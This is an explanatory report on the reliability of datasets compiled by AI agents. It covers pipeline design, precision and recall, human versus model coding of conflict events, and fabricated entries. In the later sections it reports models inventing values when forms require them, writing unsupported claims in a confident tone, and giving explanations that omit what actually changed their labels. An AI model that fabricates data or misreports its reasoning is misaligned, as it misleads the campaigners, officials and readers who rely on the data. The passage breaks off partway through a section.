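# Reliability of datasets compiled by AI agents for advocacy and policy

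## What is an agent-compiled dataset, and how is one made?

An agent-compiled dataset is a table in which agents or language models found, extracted or classified most of the entries. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on text to read and write it. An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as web search, to complete a task. Campaigners, journalists and officials use these datasets when nobody keeps a central register of what they want to count and they cannot pay people to read thousands of web pages.

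Many of these datasets list events. An event is a single occurrence with a place, a time and participants. A report is a text about an event, such as a news article or a court filing, and one event may produce forty reports or none. A record is one row of the dataset, meant to represent one event. People who use the dataset want to know about events, but the compiler can only read reports and count records. Most errors come from mismatches between events, reports and records.

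The codebook is the set of written rules for what counts as an event and how to fill in each field. These rules can greatly affect a dataset's totals. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project on organized violence, includes an incident only if it caused at least one direct death at a specific place and date, according to the *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026). ACLED, another conflict database, sets no minimum number of deaths and records five days of fighting in one area as five events. Neither rule is wrong, but the two databases' totals for the same war aren't directly comparable because they count different things.

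### Four ways of filling the table

The oldest method uses trained human coders. UCDP's staff search news archives every month for words such as "killed" and "massacre", read the results, and decide which events meet the definition. For each event they enter a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths and cite at least one source. More than 50 automatic tests then check for inconsistencies, but Högbladh notes that only a human coder may change an entry. This work requires permanent, full-time staff.

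Rule-based programs use word lists and patterns in place of a human reader. If a sentence contains a known actor, a listed verb and a target, the program writes a record. GDELT, a very large database drawn from world news, grew out of this approach. Such a program gives the same output for the same input, but it may record a headline like "Union attacks police chief over overtime" as an assault.

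In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the steps, and a language model does specific jobs within it, such as writing search queries or filling in fields from a page. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which sorts news articles automatically, broadly fits this description. An agent decides what to search for next based on what it has just found, and it decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* makes the same distinction between predefined code paths and systems that direct their own process. *Web2BigTable* (2026) formally describes a system that builds tables from the web in a loop, picking each action based on the original request and all earlier actions and results.

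The term "agent-compiled" covers both designs, since a language model does the reading in both. A fixed pipeline is easier to check because its owner can print every query and run it again. An agent may take different steps on each run, and an event may be missing from the dataset only because the agent stopped searching.

### One request, from question to published count

Suppose a campaign group asks an AI system to list police misconduct incidents in one US state in 2026. *LLM-Based Web Data Collection for Research Dataset Creation* (Berkane, Charpignon and Majumder, 2025) describes a system that has handled a very similar request. The system is a fixed pipeline built around the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one of its three tests was to collect police misconduct cases in Tennessee from 2015 to 2024. The run went through 783 web pages and cost $6.12 in model fees.

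Before any search, someone has to set the scope. They must decide whether a complaint is enough or an investigator must have upheld it, whether an off-duty drunk-driving arrest counts, and whether "in 2026" means the year of the act or of the lawsuit. They also have to decide how to count incidents. Most readers would count three officers beating one man as one incident, but Berkane and colleagues matched cases by officer, time and type of misconduct, which would probably make it three. Without a codebook that settles these questions, the model may label similar cases differently from page to page. This produces wrong labels and a total that can't be compared with last year's.

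The next step is to write the search queries. In the Berkane system, the user supplies a one-sentence description and a list of values, such as place names or years. Claude writes query templates with blanks, which the user can edit, and the program fills the blanks with every combination of values. For the invented request, the blank might be the county. Vocabulary is the weak point, because a search for "police misconduct" can miss a story headed "Deputy indicted", and no later step will recover the event.

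The program then retrieves web pages, by default from the first five pages of Google results for each query, and follows links from the relevant ones to further documents. Because search engines rank recent pages higher, the system can split a long period into intervals of at most a year and search each one separately. Splitting the search this way mattered more than anything else in the Tennessee test, where it raised the number of known cases the pipeline found from 8 to 43 out of 55 with the same language model.

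Retrieval also introduces selection bias, a systematic difference between the events in a dataset and those that occurred. A beating in a city with two newspapers leaves more traces than one in a county with none, and the agent cannot read pages behind paywalls. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) found error messages and CAPTCHA screens in place of page text in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, a collection of real extraction jobs. Events can also be missing because of reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in a dataset. A group that runs the request in December 2026 will miss incidents that become public only when a victim sues in 2027.

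Most pages a search returns are irrelevant, so the next step is to filter them. Berkane and colleagues use a small model that compares each page's title with the query, scores it from 0 to 1, and drops pages below 0.2. A higher threshold removes more irrelevant pages but also loses more real events. The proportion of irrelevant pages that rem ​ain after filtering depends on the base rate, which is the share of all screened items that belong in the dataset. Suppose the searches return 10,000 pages and 200 of them describe misconduct in scope, a base rate of 2%. A filter that keeps 90% of the relevant pages and 5% of the others will pass 180 relevant pages and 490 irrelevant ones.

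The model then reads each remaining page and fills in the officer, department, date and type of misconduct. It may record the date of the article as the date of the act. Wrong dates were the most common mistake for every method that Berkane and colleagues tried. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built on news events, had a similar problem. The dates from raw retrieval matched the true first publication in only 305 of 500 cases, and in 405 after an automatic fact-check. The model may also produce a fabricated entry, which is a record, or a value in a record, that no source supports. *The AI Committee* (Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder, 2025) lists invented values, omitted values and misread pages among the recurring faults of web-collecting agents.

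Extracted data can fit the required format and still be wrong. Brach and colleagues checked 100 extractions by a small model, GPT-5-nano, against the source pages. They had to change 272 of 858 values (31.7%), even though every extraction fitted the required format.

As a safeguard, the Berkane system makes the model copy out a short passage for each record and discards the record if that passage is not on the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely failed this check, but GPT-4.1-nano, a cheaper model, had 12.2% of its police records discarded. The copied passage is part of the record's provenance, the stored information that links each value to the passage, page and date it came from. The check does not catch errors in the page itself. In a test on natural disasters, the pipeline recorded several earthquakes as being in Cameroon because a website had listed them under the wrong country.

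By this point, many of the invented project's records describe the same few incidents. Deduplication means deciding which reports describe the same event and merging them into one record. An article in January mentions "a deputy", one in March names him, and a lawsuit in July gives a different date. Merging too little could count one beating as three, while merging too much could count two beatings by the same deputy as one. When a public health researcher tried the Berkane system on downloads of COVID-19 apps, removing duplicates and other cleaning cut 74 candidate records to 27 and took 31 minutes of manual work. Good merging stops a total from rising just because the press covered a case heavily, but it cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states this limit about its own counts.

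Then someone counts the rows and publishes. The Berkane system has Claude flag suspicious records but leaves the decision on each to the user, so a hurried group can publish without resolving the flags. The group can also turn a blank cell into a zero, or leave out the date of the search, so that readers can't tell what the total covers.

### Scoring the finished table

Two measures describe how good such a dataset is. Precision is the share of records in the dataset that are correct. Recall is the share of real events in scope that the dataset contains. Suppose, for the invented state, that the truth were somehow known:

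| Invented tally | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 150 |
| Correct records, each for a different real event | 120 |
| Wrong records (repeats, out of scope, fabricated) | 30 |
| Real events in scope | 200 |
| Real events with no correct record | 80 |

Precision = correct records ÷ all records = 120 ÷ 150 = 80%.

Recall = correct records ÷ real events = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low when either one is very low, however high the other is. Here it is 0.96 ÷ 1.4, or about 69%.

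The true total therefore equals the published count times precision divided by recall, which here is 150 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 200. If precision and recall are equal, the published total is correct even when many of the rows are wrong. A correct total may be enough for an official who wants only the scale of the problem, but a campaigner who intends to name officers needs the individual rows to be correct.

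In practice nobody knows the 200, so evaluators score records against a reference set of records that experts have checked. For Tennessee, Berkane and colleagues pooled the verified cases from five methods, including a manual search, and got 55. Their pipeline reached a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 78.2%. ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that chooses its own searches, made no errors but found only 30.9% of the cases.

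These figures somewhat overstate the pipeline's performance. Cases that all five methods missed do not lower any method's recall. The evaluators also removed duplicates and out-of-scope entries before scoring, and counted a flagged record as correct if a user could easily repair it. The raw output was therefore less precise than the 93.5% measured on the cleaned table.

Agents have improved since that test, but scores still depend heavily on what counts as correct. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty systems on filling 228 tables from Korean web sources. GPT-5.5 scored an F1 of 92.8% for listing the right rows and 53.7% when every cell in a row had to be right. On WideSearch, a similar benchmark, *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports a precision of 83.9% for individual items and 59.0% for whole rows. Jeong's tables cover closed sets, such as the winners of an election, for which a complete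 list exists. Recall is likely to be lower for police misconduct, which has no such list.

Precision takes much less work to estimate than recall. People only need to check a random selection of records, called an audit sample. For *QO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about business events in the news, experts examined 221 event-article matches that language models had accepted, and confirmed 208 (94.1%). That check could not yield recall, because the sample included nothing the models had rejected.

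The experts themselves do not always agree, and raw agreement can mislead when most items are irrelevant. Suppose two coders sort 100 articles. Both mark 4 as misconduct, both reject 88, and they split on 8, four each way. They agree 92% of the time. But each coder said yes to only 8%, so two people guessing at those rates would agree on 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

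kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A codebook is a weak standard for judging a machine if its own coders score only 0.46 when using it.

### Why a count outruns its caveats

Suppose the invented group publishes its table with a note describing it as 150 candidate records, found in a search of online sources on 5 December, of which about four in five are correct. Its report shortens this to "150 incidents identified". A legislative aide copies that line into a briefing, where it becomes "150 incidents of police misconduct this year". Each change is small and no one has lied, but the caveats are lost because the aide never opened the table, and the note wasn't in the sentence or the cell that people copied.

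ACLED's layout makes this worse. It enters 0 deaths when its sources give no information on deaths, and the warning that its figures are indicative is in the codebook, so a downloaded column doesn't include it. UCDP lists its low, best and high estimates in the same row, so anyone who copies only the best estimate has to leave out the two next to it.

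## How accurately do people, rule-based programs and language models code conflict events?

People have coded conflict events by hand for decades, so this field has more human work to compare with a machine's than almost any other field that uses agent-compiled datasets. Coding an event means filling in its record from the reports about it. The errors that matter in this comparison are classification errors, where the record gives a real, reported event the wrong type or names the wrong participants.

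### What trained coders achieve

ACLED employs about 200 people who know the regions and languages they cover. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test set for language models based on ACLED's records, describes three rounds of review. A second researcher who knows the region reads each new record. A regional manager then reviews it, mainly from the coder's English summary, because the manager may not know all the region's languages. Finally, a central team uses the English summaries to check that different regions apply the rules in the same way. If a coder misreads a Burmese article, the summary will also be misleading, and only the first reviewer is likely to check the original article.

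ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 randomly chosen events against the codebook. Five had the wrong event type (0.4%), 12 had an inaccurate location, 32 lacked a participant and 30 had some other fault. If no event falls into two of these groups, 79 events (6.2%) contained an error. When the type, place, each participant and death toll are counted as separate data points, fewer than 1% were wrong. The 0.4% error rate is low enough for someone who needs only totals by event type, but anyone publishing whole rows should expect a fault in roughly one row in sixteen.

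ACLED's own staff did this check and could examine only existing records, so it is evidence about precision but not recall.

Datasets coded by people disagree partly because they use different counting rules, as UCDP and ACLED do, and partly because they cover different kinds of event. The Strauss Center's *Armed and Social Conflict* page describes the Social Conflict Analysis Database as covering strikes, protests, riots and communal violence in Africa, Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, and ACLED as covering political violence and demonstrations around the world. A strike without a demonstration may therefore appear in the Social Conflict Analysis Database but not in ACLED.

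People can also disagree when they use the same codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite a project that sorted politicians' statements about European Union summits by who took the credit or got the blame. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and works for any number of coders. The original team reached 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many hard cases in conversation without writing down the answers.

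ACLED's low error rate shows how well permanent staff apply conventions that they share and discuss every week. A language model, like those independent coders, has only the written rules, so both should be expected to make more errors.

### GDELT and ICEWS: the rule-based record

Rule-based programs were meant to code events at a scale no human staff could match. The two best-known examples are GDELT and the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the defence company Lockheed Martin maintained. Both processed single sentences and assigned each action to a category in a fixed scheme. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) tested both in *Science*, and people still quote their figures, sometimes for claims the figures don't support.

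The study first tested reliability, meaning whether datasets that are supposed to record the same thing produce similar data. It compared GDELT's and ICEWS's protest counts for Latin American countries with the Gold Standard Report, which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation had coded by hand from local and international newswires. The correlation coefficient is 1 when two series rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The average correlation with the hand-coded counts was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS. A correlation of 0.222 means that GDELT's count accounts for about 5% of the variation in the hand-coded count. The correlation between the two programs was only a little higher, at 0.317.

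Wang and colleagues also compared GDELT and ICEWS with SPEED, a University of Illinois database that combines human and automated coding. They counted a protest as a match if both databases in a pair recorded it on the same day. GDELT and SPEED matched on 17.2% of protests, and ICEWS and SPEED matched on 10.3%.

The correlations improved when Wang and colleagues compared weekly or monthly totals instead of daily ones, and when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014. The programs could detect a national wave of unrest but tracked unrest poorly in ordinary weeks.

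The second test concerned validity, or whether the records referred to real protests. GDELT had stored web addresses for most of its records since April 2013, which made it possible to go back to the articles:

1. GDELT held 431,549 protest records up to 2 July 2014.
2. Of these, 344,481 had a working link.
3. Filtering by keyword and date, and removing duplicates, left 113,932 records that looked like separate, current protests.
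4. A machine-learning classifier accepted 49.5% of those as real protests. The rest were non-events or protests that somebody had only planned.

Wang and colleagues concluded that 21% of GDELT's valid links pointed to a true protest. The other 79% were not all invented, because they include duplicates: a real protest that GDELT recorded five times counts as one success and four failures. Among distinct records that seemed to be on topic, about half were real, and a hand check of 1,000 records gave a roughly similar result. The published steps don't multiply out to 21%: 49.5% of 113,932 is about 56,400, which is 16% of the 344,481 records. The 21% probably counts distinct web addresses, since one article can produce several records.

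ICEWS did much better on this test. About 80% of its keyword-filtered records were judged to be protests, though it too recorded some events more than once.

Wang and colleagues trace many of the errors to the method. A program that reads one sentence at a time can't tell an article about a protest's anniversary from news of a new protest, so old events were recorded again as new ones. GDELT also kept adding news sources, so a rise in its counts could reflect more sources rather than more protests. It leans towards English-language news, as *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes, so it under-records conflicts covered mainly by local-language outlets.

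### Small open models on Nigeria and Cameroon

A language model reads the whole article, so it can usually recognise an anniversary piece, but it still has to choose the right category. The most detailed test of this on African conflicts is Muki and Owolabi's *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026). They used four small models that anyone can download, with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also built two adapted models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by training existing ones on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

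The sample for each country was 1,000 ACLED events from 2020 to 2024, half involving state forces and half involving other armed groups. Each model read the short description in the ACLED record and chose one of ACLED's six event types: battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments.

| Model | Same type as ACLED, Nigeria | Same type as ACLED, Cameroon | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians, Cameroon | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles, Cameroon |
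|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 of 339 | 1 of 362 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 of 339 | 3 of 362 |

The adapted models look close to ACLED's own standard, but the test was easier for them because they had already learned how ACLED's researchers phrase things. Those researchers write the event descriptions and choose the labels, and the models had trained on tens of thousands of such pairs. An agent that compiles a dataset from the web starts from raw newspaper articles, which would be harder to code.

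The two right-hand columns matter most to a human rights group. ACLED codes fights between armed groups as battles and one-sided attacks on civilians as violence against civilians. Gemma miscoded 18.3% of Cameroonian battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Those 62 errors alone could raise a count of attacks on civilians by 17%. In Nigeria, Gemma miscoded 11.25% of battles in the same way.

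Putting a few solved examples into the prompt, the usual remedy, didn't work reliably. With five examples, Gemma's rate in Cameroon fell from 18.3% to 10.0%, but OLMo's rose from 4.1% to 11.2% and Mistral's from 4.7% to 10.6%. Llama's rates for both kinds of mistake ended up at about 3.5%. Because a prompt that improves one model can make another worse, a project that switches models can't rely on a prompt it tested on the old one.

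Muki and Owolabi also found that every model used the label "violence against civilians" less often for events involving state forces than for those involving other armed groups. In Nigeria the gap ranged from 18.2 percentage points for Gemma to 36.4 for Llama, and was 30.7 and 31.7 points for the two adapted models. The paper's abstract gives 36.5%, which doesn't match the detailed results for the adapted models. Muki and Owolabi interpret the gap as a bias in favour of the state.

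The measure compares the models' labels between groups of events without accounting for ACLED's labels, so it cannot show how much of a gap the models introduced. AfroConfliBERT agreed with ACLED on 97.2% of the Nigerian events and differed on only 28. With about 500 events in each group, those 28 labels can account for at most 5.6 points of the 30.7-point gap. At least 25 points were already in ACLED's labels, perhaps because the Nigerian army spends much of its time fighting armed groups.

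A fairer comparison uses only the events that ACLED coded as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised these events 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces were involved, OLMo 12.5 points less often and AfroConfliLLAMA 6.6 points less often. Llama showed no gap. In Cameroon, OLMo recognised state violence 8.9 points more often than violence by other groups. Some models are therefore biased by type of actor, but the size and direction of the bias vary by model and country. A group that used Mistral to document army abuses in Nigeria would miss many cases.

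Wording could change the label too. Muki and Owolabi inserted or swapped single words and phrases in the descriptions and counted how often the label changed. In Cameroon, "violating human rights" changed the label in four of six trials (66.7%, confidence interval 22% to 96%), too few for a precise estimate. The Nigerian results are firmer. In 114 trials each, adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon the same two phrases changed 16.7% and 14.9% of labels, which is hard to distinguish from the 12.2% for neutral edits.

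Some of these phrases add information as well as tone, so not every change of label is a mistake. Soldiers who were "violating human rights", for example, may well have attacked civilians. But a government press office and an opposition newspaper will choose different words for the same clash, and a small model may classify it differently depending on which article it is given. The adapted models changed labels much less often, and AfroConfliBERT changed none in Cameroon.

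When one of the four unadapted models changed its label, the explanation it was asked to give usually changed too, but mentioned the inserted words in only 8% to 18% of cases. Machine-written justifications in a dataset are therefore weak evidence that the accompanying labels are right.

### Getting the label right without following the rules

A model can also pick the right label by relying on the everyday meaning of a category's name instead of its definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to tell these two apart. The researchers gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a news text and two named actors, and asked what the first actor had done to the second. The models had 15 possible answers, some of which depend on fine rules. Under the codebook, a prisoner's hunger strike is a threat when he announces it, a protest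 when he carries it out, and yielding when he ends it after negotiations.

The models were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.457, no better than an older dictionary-based program, which scored 0.463. Short definitions raised the models' average to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633.

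He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook but kept every definition. A coder who follows the rules should give the same answers, but on average the models changed 21.2% of their labels across 312 test items. Accuracy only rose from 61.9% to 62.5%, because nearly as many labels became wrong as became right. A project that reports only overall accuracy would miss this dependence on the prompt's layout, even though it could change any table that breaks the data down by region or by actor.

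In a harder test, He and colleagues attached the category names to the wrong definitions, so that a model following the definitions would label a protest "mobilize". Scores against the swapped definitions fell to between 0.06 and 0.19. The models may have ignored the definitions, or they may have been confused by contradictory guidance, since the instructions and some of the definitions still contained the original names. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. The result is still a reason for care when a codebook defines an ordinary word like "attack" or "protest" more narrowly than a dictionary does.

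### Where models match or beat people

Other studies have found the opposite. For *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) used 210 Spanish news articles about a programme to pay off town councils' debts. They asked four commercial models from 2023 and 2024, and 146 students at a Spanish university, which municipalities each article mentioned, how many there were, whether the article criticised the municipal government, who made the criticism and who was its target. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own, which they reached by having two people read every article and discussing every disagreement.

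All four models beat the students on all five tasks. The stronger models did better on difficult articles than the students did on easy ones, and were more consistent when asked twice. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered everything for $2.28.

The students are a fair stand-in for the people many projects hire, but not for ACLED's regional specialists. They took part for course credit, and the median student spent about 17 minutes on three articles and all the questions. The expert readers in this study agreed with each other on 82% to 91% of answers, depending on the task, and the models fell slightly short of that level. The scoring was lenient on the two hardest questions, where naming any one of several correct answers counted as fully right.

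*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that the best models agreed with a reference set on 87% to 93% of codes. Two experts in humanitarian needs assessment built the reference set with a clear codebook and plenty of time. The study argues that aid agencies rarely work under such conditions. Programme staff often do the coding under time pressure and without training in the codebook, so the models may be more consistent than the work they would replace. This is a sensible comparison for small campaign groups too, since their realistic alternative to a model is often a tired volunteer. However, the models coded interview transcripts, and coding what a person said is a different task from deciding what happened in a village from conflicting reports.

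*Digitizing and Generating Social Conflict Data with Artificial Intelligence* reports the favourable result closest to conflict data. It describes how to scan reference books on past unrest and use a language model to turn the text into records. The dates, places and descriptions were accurate for books on Latin America after 1492 and on Imperial Russia, but less accurate for a source on Tokugawa Japan. Setting up the process cost more than briefing research assistants, but it produced results faster for most sources. A historian had already selected the events in each book and described them in order, so the task required much less judgement than coding events from news reports.

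### Why the results differ

The size of the model explains part of the disagreement. Semnani and colleagues asked three models to sort news articles in 20 languages into 25 event types. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 79.6%, the smaller GPT-4o mini 69.8%, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, 59.5%. The gap was far wider in languages with little text online, such as Somali, where the three scored 80.4%, 58.1% and 24.0%. Results from small models, such as those for Nigeria and Cameroon, are therefore poor predictors of how a large commercial model would perform. They still matter because groups with sensitive files or little money often choose a small model that runs on their own computers.

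Training on examples can make up for a model's smaller size. A model with 8 billion parameters that Semnani and colleagues trained on ACLED-based records scored 87.5% on event type, well above GPT-4o, but it lost this advantage when an article involved unfamiliar participants. When the task was to name the participants from a list of 10,707 groups and institutions, the trained model scored 82.7% overall but only 12.6% for participants that had not appeared in its training data. GPT-4o, in the best system that used no training examples, scored 45.7% overall and 20.0% for the same unfamiliar participants. Armed groups often split and rename themselves, so a model trained on older records will struggle with the new names. Event type and participants therefore need separate scores. ACLED's own coders also made mistakes most often on participants.

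The number of categories matters at least as much. When He and colleagues scored the same small models with the fuller codebook, the models reached 0.914 on the choice between conflict and cooperation, 0.808 on four categories and 0.633 on all 15. Much of the favourable evidence comes from simpler questions, such as whether an article contains criticism.

An uneven mix of events can also inflate a score. Nearly all the Korean articles in the LEMONADE test were about peaceful protests, so a program that always answers "peaceful protest" scores 98.8% on them. GPT-4o scored 85.6% on the same articles.

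The human-coded reference set may itself be wrong. Tai and Li tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on short news reports of political violence in Pakistan, using 12 event types. For government attacks on civilians, its precision was 85% and its recall 46%, so it missed more than half of them. Gemma made the opposite error in Cameroon, labelling too many events as attacks on civilians. But when Tai and Li read a sample of the disagreements between Llama and the human coders, they found near-identical reports of security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. The coders had labelled some of these as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants. No model could match both, and further training on these labels would only teach it the inconsistency.

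Other errors came from the codebook. Its definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification also included any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li rewrote the entries for assassination and "other". With no change to the model, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on reports set aside for testing. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, had trouble with the same distinction and also improved with the new wording. But rewrites don't always transfer between models. In their European Union example, a change that improved Gemma's results made Llama's worse.

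*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) includes the most recent models in any of these tests. The researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and turned each coding task into a yes-or-no question. Thirteen models answered, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the same texts without discussing them.

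In the seven studies where the three people agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, alpha was only 0.28 among the people and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models. People and models also had difficulty with the same texts. In the first seven studies, the models matched a given coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66% when they didn't. For one task, a clearer codebook raised agreement among the three people from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement also rose for several recent models, but two of the 7-billion-parameter models did worse with the longer instructions.

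This is good evidence that a strong current model is about as reliable as a careful person who has read the codebook once. It doesn't show that the model would match a trained team. The three coders had no training and no chance to compare notes, and Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more. None of the 14 tasks involved sorting violent events by type. Muki and Owolabi, He and colleagues, Tai and Li, and Semnani and colleagues did test this, but with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or open models of at most 70 billion parameters. A newer model will probably score higher, but its users would have to measure how often it mistakes a battle for a massacre in Cameroon by testing it on events that people have already coded with care.

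## Why do agents record things that no source says?

Besides misclassifying events that sources report, agents also record things that never happened or that nobody has established. This happens in four ways. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, based on the request for police misconduct incidents in one US state.

| How the error arises | Record in the dataset | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
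| The agent invents an event | "Deputy used a Taser on a handcuffed man, 3 May" | No page mentions any such incident |
| The agent invents a value for a real event | "Injured: 2", for a real beating | The only article gives no number of injured |
| A rumour or forecast becomes a fact | "Six officers dismissed" | A union official guessed that six officers might lose their jobs |
| The source is itself fabricated | "Officer charged with theft" | A machine-written news site made up the charge, and the agent copied it correctly |

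Invented events and values are fabricated entries in the strict sense. A rumour or copied falsehood is harder to detect because it comes from a real page.

### Invented events

A language model produces text that is likely to follow from what came before, so it can easily produce a plausible police incident that no source describes. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) analysed 1,000 reports by agents that search the web and write up their findings. Over 39% of the failures arose while the agents were writing the reports, often as unsupported content in a professional tone. This figure doesn't measure the share of statements that were invented.

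Agents may be more likely to guess about obscure events than about imaginary ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about artworks and research papers, some fictitious and some real but little known. The models tended to decline questions about the fictitious items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen traces of an obscure item in training, which makes it more likely to guess. A beating that only one county weekly reported would be similarly obscure.

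Web search greatly reduces invented sources, but it reduces invented details less. In their main test, Fan and colleagues asked hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for each claim, and a separate model then looked up the sources and checked them. The results for research questions were:

| Model | Cited source wrong or non-existent | Claim not supported by the source |
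|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Many research papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they had to fill in details they hadn't read. An agent that sees only the first paragraph of a paywalled article also has to fill in the rest. Search didn't help everywhere. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's error rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

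These questions were chosen to be hard, and ordinary use produces far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, but doesn't state whether the models could search. Progress has been slower on some tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models writing code named software packages that don't exist. For five recent models, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages they named didn't exist, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024.

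None of these tests measured how often agents invent events in a dataset. The closest evidence is the Tennessee police test, where ChatGPT Deep Research recorded no false cases. Together with the results on sources and details, this suggests that agents with search seldom invent whole events and more often get details of real ones wrong. Even rare inventions can do harm, as when English police cited a football match that never took place.

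### Invented values

A pipeline usually makes the model return a form with fixed fields, such as date, type of misconduct and number injured. If a field is required and the article doesn't contain the answer, the model can either guess or return a form that the program rejects. Many models guess because developers train them hard to return valid forms. Models have filled in casualty figures in terrorism records this way.

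Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked them to describe how people had reacted, changing only the format of the answer. In prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. With a form that required a value, it did so in all 40. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", it never did. The extra option works because it lets the model give an honest answer that the form accepts.

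The type of field matters too. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It had to pick the customer's mood from a fixed list, and invented one in all 20 trials. In the text field for a quotation, it wrote each time that none was available, but the fixed list had no room for such a disclaimer. Event datasets tend to use fixed lists for the fields that people count, such as the type of event and who was responsible.

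A "not stated" option doesn't work for every model. Even when they could choose "insufficient evidence", all nine open models that Usman tested invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Most of these models had also invented reactions in prose, so the form was only part of the cause. When the form required a mood, an explicit instruction not to infer one made no difference to four of six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. That is honest, but a program that needs a completed form will treat the refusal as a crash, and a developer may respond by making the program retry until it gets a value.

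A model's score on one such test is a poor guide to its score on another. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models about a figure missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented evidence for the figure. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%, although Opus had been far better than GPT-5.5 at resisting the pressure to make up entries for Usman's required fields.

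A dataset also has to distinguish "not stated" from a blank. *ExtractBench* (2026) separates fields the model explicitly marks as empty from fields missing from its output. An empty mark means the model found no value in the source, while a missing field may mean it overlooked one. ACLED loses a similar distinction by entering 0 deaths when its sources give no figure.

### Rumours and forecasts recorded as facts

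Larger projects divide the work among several agents. One might search, another summarise the pages and a third fill in the table from the summary. If the summary leaves out "according to an anonymous post", the agent filling in the table can't put it back. Repetition makes this worse, because a guess copied by five websites can look independently confirmed.

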